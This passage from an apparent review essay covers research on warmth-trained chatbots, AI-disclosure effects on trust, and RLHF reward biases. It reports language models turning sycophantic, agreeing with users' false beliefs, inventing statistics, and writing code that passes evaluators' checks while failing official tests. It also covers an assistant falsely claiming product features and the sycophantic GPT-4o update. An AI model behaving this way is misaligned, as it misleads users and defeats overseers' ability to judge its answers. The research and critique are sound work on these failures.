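Compliments can also make a chatbot seem insincere when it comes to agree with the user. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, assigned 224 people to a model that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either changed its position to match theirs or kept its own. When the model adopted their view, people found it less authentic and trusted it less if it was complimentary, but found it more authentic and trusted it more if it was neutral. They seem to have recognised obvious flattery but taken agreement without praise as a good sign.

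The evidence is less clear on how a humanlike manner affects trust after a mistake. *Humanizing Machines* describes research in which humanlike cues raised people's expectations, so that a single failure made them angrier and less satisfied. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it seemed more human.

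### Training models to sound warmer

The experiments on voice, names and pictures changed the manner of an answer but kept its facts fixed. Making a model warmer may also change the facts it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this happens.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of its replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with caring language, reassurance, informal wording and an inclusive "we". They told it to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy, and not to use emojis or make the replies much longer. They then compared a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. The full instructions are in an earlier version of the paper, *Training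 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b on these replies, meaning they trained the finished models further. They then put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

| Type of question | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
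|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, a large change given that the original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for any of the four tasks.

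The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives an example on its page about the study. Most models will correctly deny that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help. The researchers also asked the warm version of Mistral-Small who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up that had not happened, thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney replaced.

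### When users were sad or mistaken

People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already think. To imitate this, Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences to the same questions. These expressed an emotion, closeness or deference to the model, the importance of the answer, or a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

Warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on unaltered questions and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness, the largest change from any of the personal remarks. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users showed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change it.

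Both the original and warm models made more errors when users stated a false belief, but the increase was larger for the warm models. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in these cases, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

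A person might soften the truth to avoid hurting a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to do the same from human conversations, in which kindness and honesty sometimes conflict. Or they may learn it from human ratings that reward warmth over correctness.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so as a control the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the condition. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and significantly so in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

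The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only the standard tests could easily have missed the increase in errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

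It is less certain which part of the warm style reduced accuracy. The rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings as well as to use a friendly tone, and a model trained on many examples of validation may learn to validate beliefs too. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies could also have differed in other ways. A model trained to disagree kindly might stay accurate, but they did not test one.

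When the researchers instead gave three of the models a standing instruction to be warm, without any training, accuracy fell by less and only on some tasks. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama model, both when users stated false beliefs. The size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown, because all five models date from 2024 and commercial developers may use training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better.

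### Do people accept more errors from a warm chatbot?

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors but did not test whether people believed them. Yazan and colleagues measured both reliance and accuracy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. The chatbot gave each person three correct answers and three incorrect ones, chosen at random. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's incorrect answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

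Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Warmth did not change how much they checked, which depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots.

People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm, but their accuracy did not noticeably change. This can happen because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong option. If agreement with correct answers stayed the same, warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the study used only six questions, so the result could depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

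Other findings on warmth and personality are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and others in which warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept it. They also cite one by Takayanagi and others in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm and neutral chatbots were equally accurate because the researchers had fixed the answers. A model trained to be warm might also make more errors, which would add to the harm. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and readers accept half of them, and so believe 10. If warmth training raises the wrong answers to 27 and readers still accept half, they will believe 13 or 14. If warmth also leads them to accept 60% of wrong answers, they will believe about 16. In this invented example, more than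 half of the added harm would occur even if warmth had no effect on trust.

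## When does polished text lower trust?

Polished text can lower trust when it makes readers think that a machine wrote something they expected a person to write. Readers who don't suspect this usually respond well to the same polish. Both reactions matter because people now read text written by models in emails, posts and research papers as well as in chatbots, often with no sign of where it came from.

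### Polish when nobody mentions AI

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers judge people who write with AI. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for each opinion, which the participant could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs, and the researchers didn't mention AI to them.

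On 100-point scales, these readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and rated their writers 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up study, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to send to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. The difference was 2.49 pence when the AI had greatly changed how a writer came across and 0.58 pence when it had changed this little.

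Readers were responding partly to content. Their ratings shifted by an average of 4.8 points when the model rewrote a full paragraph, but by 10.5 points when it had only the writer's level of agreement and had to supply the arguments itself. The money also measures trust in a person's fairness rather than belief in their claims.

### When readers learn that AI helped

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, kept the wording fixed and changed what readers believed about how it was written. They had 261 people in Japan read up to four short texts each and rate the supposed author. They then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked them to rate the author again. In fact, GPT-4o had written all 18 texts, which ranged from an encyclopedia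 entry to a letter of apology.

The author's ratings for trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability fell more as the announced percentage of AI rose. The paper reports the changes in ratings but not the averages before and after. Its estimates imply that the author of a factual text lost hardly any trustworthiness at 0% AI, about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale at 50%, and about 1.6 points at 100%. This assumes that the researchers standardised the percentages, as the results suggest. Trustworthiness fell by a further 0.3 points for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. The drops were smaller among people who said they knew more about AI.

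Participants also saw the same prose differently. After the announcement, 132 comments described the style as mechanical, unnatural or something similar. One participant who believed that a person had written a whole report called its author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere".

Participants rated a text twice, with an announcement in between, so they could probably guess the study's purpose, and some may have lowered their ratings because they thought they should. The ratings also concern the author, and someone who passes off a model's apology as their own may seem lazy or insincere. A chatbot that answers a question isn't claiming someone else's work as its own.

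Readers can also penalise the message. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that AI had generated a message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it. Those who learned this only afterwards trusted the institution behind the message less. Those who never learned it did not suspect AI.

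Labeling text as AI-generated may lower its credibility without making its arguments less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 experiment, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an expert AI model, labeled as coming from a human policy expert, or not labeled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made information seem less accurate and a policy less interesting, but did not significantly change support for the policy.

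### Research summaries and expert readers

Experts did not clearly penalise AI in Akpinar and colleagues' study of research summaries. About half of the 69 participants knew which of the three kinds of abstract they were reading, and the rest had to guess.

| Average trust, from −2 to 2 | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, model-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
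| Model-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew that a model had written an entire abstract trusted it only 0.03 points more than readers who had to guess the source. This doesn't support Akpinar and colleagues' suggestion that openness about AI raises trust even in such abstracts. Informed readers did trust the other two kinds of abstract more than readers who had to guess did, but with so few people in each group, this could be chance. When the informed readers compared all three versions, 55% preferred the edited one, so knowing that a model had polished a colleague's abstract did not put them off.

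The readers who had to guess identified the source correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as chance would predict. One praised a model-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher", while another attributed a person's needlessly complicated phrases to a model. Readers' trust did not vary significantly with what they believed about the source. But they judged only ten abstracts to be fully model-written, too few to rule out that they trust text less when they believe a model wrote it.

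These readers may have been unusually tolerant, since all of them had used language models and most worked in the technology industry or universities. Readers may also care less about the author's sincerity in an abstract than in a letter, because an abstract is impersonal.

### Can readers recognise a machine's style?

Readers can't hold a model's style against a text if they can't tell that a model wrote it. The Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues shows that readers can at first mistake a model's smooth prose for human writing. Each pair of passages contained GPT-4o's continuation of a text and a human passage from the original. One generated passage was about a mushroom expert who loves mushrooms, loves their smell, shape and colours, and loves how they appear after rain.

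Participants found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Participants who got no feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and when they felt most certain, they were wrong more often than right. They also expected AI to write in a stiff, formal style, which misled them when the human passage was more formal.

Participants who learned the right answer after each pair answered correctly 65.1% of the time and improved over time. They relied less on readability, though they still used it, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. People who often used AI did no better than others, so ordinary use may not improve performance in the same way.

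Specialists can be much better at telling machine text from human text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 people with research experience in language technology identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time across nine languages. Their accuracy ranged from about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some news. The clues included vague claims with few names or numbers, a formulaic structure, a consistently neutral or positive tone, bullet points and bold type. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when the researchers prompted the models to avoid these features.

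Wang and colleagues also asked ten people which texts they preferred. They report that people tended to prefer human text when they could recognise it and machine text when they couldn't. Where recognition was harder, people chose machine text at least two-thirds of the time, but two of the three texts on offer were machine-written, so random choices would also have favoured machine text two-thirds of the time. The preference for recognisable human writing may also reflect its quality, since the specialists found the machine-written student essays wordy and shallow.

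There is little direct evidence that readers trust text less because it sounds like a chatbot. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64% of participants said they had judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. These participants rated AI-altered posts as less trustworthy than human ones, while those who said they hadn't used this clue rated the altered posts as slightly more trustworthy. The correlation was weak (−0.18), and cause and effect may be reversed, because people who disliked the altered posts could have explained their ratings afterwards by saying the posts sounded like AI.

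### How polish can help and hurt at once

Suspicion seems to lower trust most when readers think they are looking at a mixture of human and machine writing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by people, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Readers who think all the profiles come from the same kind of source have less reason to distrust one host in particular.

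A simple model shows how polish can have opposite effects. Suppose polish adds *g* points of trust because the text seems clearer and more competent, and certainty that a machine wrote the text would subtract *c* points. If polish also raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a machine wrote it from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the overall change in trust is

*g* − *c* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

With invented values of 0.3 for *g* and 0.8 for *c*, a rise in suspicion from 10% to 30% leaves a gain of 0.14 points, while a rise from 10% to 80% gives a loss of 0.26 points. The same polished email could therefore make a reader who has rarely seen chatbot prose more trusting and one who recognises the style at once less trusting. Polish would also stop raising trust as more readers learned to recognise the style, even if they liked clear writing just as much.

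By assumption, the penalty in the model grows in proportion to suspicion. The penalty can be small or absent if readers accept the use of AI, as the experts apparently did with edited abstracts.

Someone using a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so polish can't make them suspect it. Knowing this may still lower their trust overall, since Li and Aral found that people trusted identical information less when it appeared as generative search. But a smooth answer could seem more reliable than a clumsy one from the same chatbot.

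### Does suspicion help readers reject false text?

Suspicion would be useful if it lowered trust mainly in false text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested true and false headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". The researchers attribute it to readers assuming that AI had written the headlines with no human supervision.

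This looks like a general loss of trust rather than better discernment, which helps readers mainly when most of the headlines are false.

In an experiment that Lin and Zhang published in March 2026, 433 participants rated the credibility of science posts. An AI disclosure label lowered their ratings of correct posts and raised their ratings of false ones. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, GPT-4 had written all eight posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, using health rumours that experts had debunked. The label was therefore accurate on every post but didn't help readers tell which ones were true. Some readers may have assumed that a machine is an impartial source. With only eight posts, the higher ratings for false ones could depend on which rumours the researchers picked.

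Labels on images can have similar side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people were less likely to believe true claims when a label identified the accompanying picture as AI-generated. The researchers also suspect that readers take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true.

These studies used explicit labels. Suspicion that arises from style might work differently, for instance by prompting readers to check a claim. But knowing who wrote a text helps only if one kind of author is wrong more often. Suppose a website has 100 human posts, 10 of them false, and 100 machine-written posts, 30 of them false. A reader who accepts 80% of posts, regardless of truth, has a discernment of zero. If the reader learns to recognise machine-written posts and accepts only 50% of them, acceptance falls to about 67% for true posts and 58% for false ones, a discernment of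 about 9 points.

All of that improvement comes from telling the two kinds of author apart. Among the machine-written posts, the reader still accepts true and false ones equally often. Likewise, a chatbot user can't tell which answers are wrong by recognising the machine's style, because the machine wrote all of them.

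## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Readers' reactions to style also affect how models write, because RLHF trains models on people's ratings. In one experiment, people accepted 41% of a small model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. Critics later found serious flaws in that model's training, so the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is uncertain. There is better evidence that reward models favour confident wording even when the answer is wrong.

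### Three ways to score an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward measures what developers really want, such as whether an answer is correct. Measuring it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- The human reward is the verdict of a person who usually works alone and in a hurry.
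- The proxy reward is an automatic score that stands in for that person during training. It normally comes from a reward model.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher proxy reward without doing what its developers wanted. People often notice this at once. Wen and colleagues mention a model that learned to score well on an automatic summarization metric by writing barely readable summaries.

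Reward hacking is harder to notice when the reward model makes the same mistakes as people. For example, if hurried raters accept invented statistics, a reward model trained on their ratings probably will too, and a language model that learns to invent statistics will get high scores from both.

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *T* the share of correct answers that people accept and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false positive rate). Then

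approval = *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. If its wrong answers become convincing enough that people accept 60% of them, approval rises to 65%. To reach 65% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 83% of the time. On a hard task, learning to argue more convincingly may be much easier than learning to give more correct answers.

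### The experiment

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

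The models were Llama 2 for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder for APPS, both with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. The researchers first trained them to imitate good answers, then used RLHF with one of three proxy rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments for answers to such questions.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
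- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then hired people to judge answers to 250 questions from each task, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. When fully confident, they earned $9 for a correct judgment and $1 for a wrong one.

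| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose even though the models gave hardly any more correct answers. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

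People also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward, the QuALITY model was right about half the time both before and after RLHF. When exactly half the answers are right, discernment is 100% minus twice the share of wrong judgments, so it fell from about 18 points to 4. If the model trained with the task-specific reward was also right half the time, discernment fell from about 14 points to −17, meaning people were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

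The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the reward used in training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

### How the models convinced people

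One QuALITY question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the same wrong answer before and after RLHF. Before, it argued that publishers might earn more from publication fees. Afterwards, it gave figures that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

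In other arguments, the model supported the wrong answer with real but selective quotations from the passage. It also contradicted itself less after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

On APPS programming problems, wrong programs written after RLHF could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator tried. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Programs written after RLHF also had fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as crashes on unusual input.

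The wrong programs were harder to read after RLHF, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. So ease of reading can't explain why people accepted more of these programs. Most of the other tactics changed content as well as style. Inventing a statistic, for example, adds a false claim.

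### What the critics found

One limit of the study is that evaluators had only three minutes with a 5,000-token passage, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, they could have looked for the quotations in the passage. Another is that the programming reward was designed to resemble the evaluators' own way of checking, which makes it less surprising that they accepted incorrect programs from a model trained on it.

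Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. During RLHF on QuALITY, the model received only about the first tenth of each passage, which was too little to determine the correct answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

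The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, but the reward could still depend on how plausible the argument sounded. On APPS, the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the RLHF stage on QuALITY with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%.

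They blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking in the original training, but their results don't support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They also counted a result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose, so they would have missed a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same.

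They also didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and we don't know whether people would have found those wrong answers more convincing than before.

In a published reply, the original team said the flawed rewards were deliberate. They had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They added that cutting off long text is common in widely used training software, and that they had never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive.

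The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since raters often judge an answer without reading everything behind it. It is less convincing about the model being trained, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore evidence of what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, but not of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the reported effects are probably greatly overstated.

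### What reward models favour

Researchers can also examine reward models directly by giving them pairs of answers that differ in one feature and seeing which scores higher.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking, on plain answers and on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models scored the plain one higher. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

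Training a model on scores that favor assertive answers rewards it for dropping hedges even when it is likely to be wrong. This preference may come partly from human raters, since the paid workers who checked responses for errors found the fewest in assertive ones.

Fein and colleagues could largely remove this bias. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction *d* (scaled to length 1) that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction before the reward model computed its score:

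*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*) *d*

After this change, each reward model scored plain wording higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged wording higher on the rest. The reward models therefore already contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general bias toward plain statements had hidden it.

**Length.** *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper, says reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. Some newer models no longer do this. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either short or padded to about 480 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred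 a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Some preference for length is also justified. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores rise with length when the extra words add real information.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared answers that were identical except for one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers often use as a judge, preferred the version with bold text about 90% of the time, and one reward model did so 95.5% of the time. But that reward model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, so reward models don't favour every kind of formatting.

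A reward model can learn to prefer lists from only a few examples. In one experiment, researchers removed all examples with lists from the training data, and the resulting reward model chose answers with lists 51% of the time. When they added examples favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Language models trained with these reward models then used more bold text and lists than before.

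A model is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them regardless of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took questions that contained a misconception and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a substantial share of the questions. Training on those scores would encourage a model to confirm the user's mistake.

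Telling the rater to avoid sycophancy may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma judged answers by the written principles that Anthropic uses for its model Claude, which discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to these judgments still rewarded sycophancy. Refitting it so that it could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight made it less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

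Sycophancy is also harder to remove than a preference for plain wording. Fein and colleagues could not correct it by removing a single direction. They suggest that such biases are mixed with real signs of quality and with each other, so fixing one can push training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and others in which training a model to exploit only a preference for length, or only a preference for agreement, made it both write longer answers and agree more.

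These tests show what training would encourage, but they don't measure whether people believe the resulting answers.

### When a model stops admitting that it doesn't know

Training for approval can also make a model claim things it has no information about. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The researchers simulated a shop where an assistant helps a customer find a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The customer can see only the prices.

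The researchers controlled the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. They recorded how often Llama-3-8b, a small Meta model, claimed the product had the feature, both before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
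| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the model reported this 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% of the time afterwards. Its positive claims also became much less informative to customers, because the gap between how often it made them when they were true and when they were false shrank from about 76 percentage points to 30.

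Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims were much less closely tied to the facts, but its internal beliefs had not deteriorated as much. RLHF seems mostly to have made the model's claims less faithful to its internal beliefs, rather than making those beliefs less accurate.

RLHF also led to more statements that were true but misleading. One of the paper's examples is a claim that a fund has "demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of its high risks.

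The simulated shop is an extreme case because the reward favoured pleasing the customer immediately, while a real shop would also have to deal with returns and complaints. The study measured what the assistant claimed but didn't test whether customers found its false claims more believable than before. But if customers treat a plain statement as a sign of certainty, as players of the trivia game with Marvin did, replacing "I don't know" with "yes" removes a warning they would have used.

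### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT and available to hundreds of millions of people. An update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

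The usual tests did not reveal the problem, as was also true of the models that researchers trained to sound warm. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

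By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to delay a release over such concerns even when users' ratings are good.

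This case provides better evidence than the experiments do that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. The case also concerns feedback from users, who may want comfort or agreement, whereas many developers pay raters to judge answers by written criteria. Nobody reported whether the update led people to believe more false claims.

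### What changes when a computer can check the answer?

A program can check some answers automatically, by comparing the solution to a mathematics problem with a known result or by running code on a set of tests. The reward then depends on whether the answer passes, so a more persuasive argument does not increase it.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models for the same two tasks with the oracle reward, which required choosing the correct option on QuALITY and passing every test on APPS. People then judged answers to 160 of the original questions. The models gave more correct answers than before training, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This supports the idea that flaws in the proxy rewards had made wrong answers more convincing.

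More answers were correct, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY, the reward did not depend on the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so people may have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because they doubted the arguments in general. On APPS, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

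Checking the final answer doesn't ensure that the explanation is clear or even true, and a reader may reject a correct answer because its explanation is poor.

The check also has to be thorough, because a model can exploit a weak test much as it can exploit a hurried rater. The original APPS reward was automatic, with no person rating the programs during training. It failed because two easy tests cover very little of what a program has to do.

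Many questions have no such check, such as whether a summary leaves out something important or whether someone should accept a job offer, and a medical answer may take an expert hours to verify. Developers then have to rely on human or model judgment, but they can ask for it in better ways. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately than in datasets that recorded only an overall preference. They think this is because the separate questions have less to do with formatting. Developers can also give raters more time, the source documents and tools for checking, which makes raters less likely to reward a convincing wrong answer.

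## Which interface designs help readers judge accuracy instead of polish?

Even a model trained on careful judgments will sometimes be wrong, so designers also try to help readers notice errors. They add warnings, show how confident the model is, display evidence, or make readers think before they accept an answer. Most of the designs researchers have tested changed how much people trusted answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The largest improvement in that ability came from an evidence display that the researchers had set by hand to always be right, but the software meant to run the display did little better than chance.

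### General warnings

Many chatbots show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Because the line is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, it can help readers tell the difference only by prompting them to check answers or read them more critically.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 500 adults in the United States. One group of 116 saw only the usual one-line warning. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either the general risks of language models or the risks of using them for health. Some participants also read cards about how models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five conversations with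 ChatGPT, on subjects such as prediabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

Average trust in language models for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with only the ordinary line and 2.73 after the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Explaining how models work had no significant further effect.

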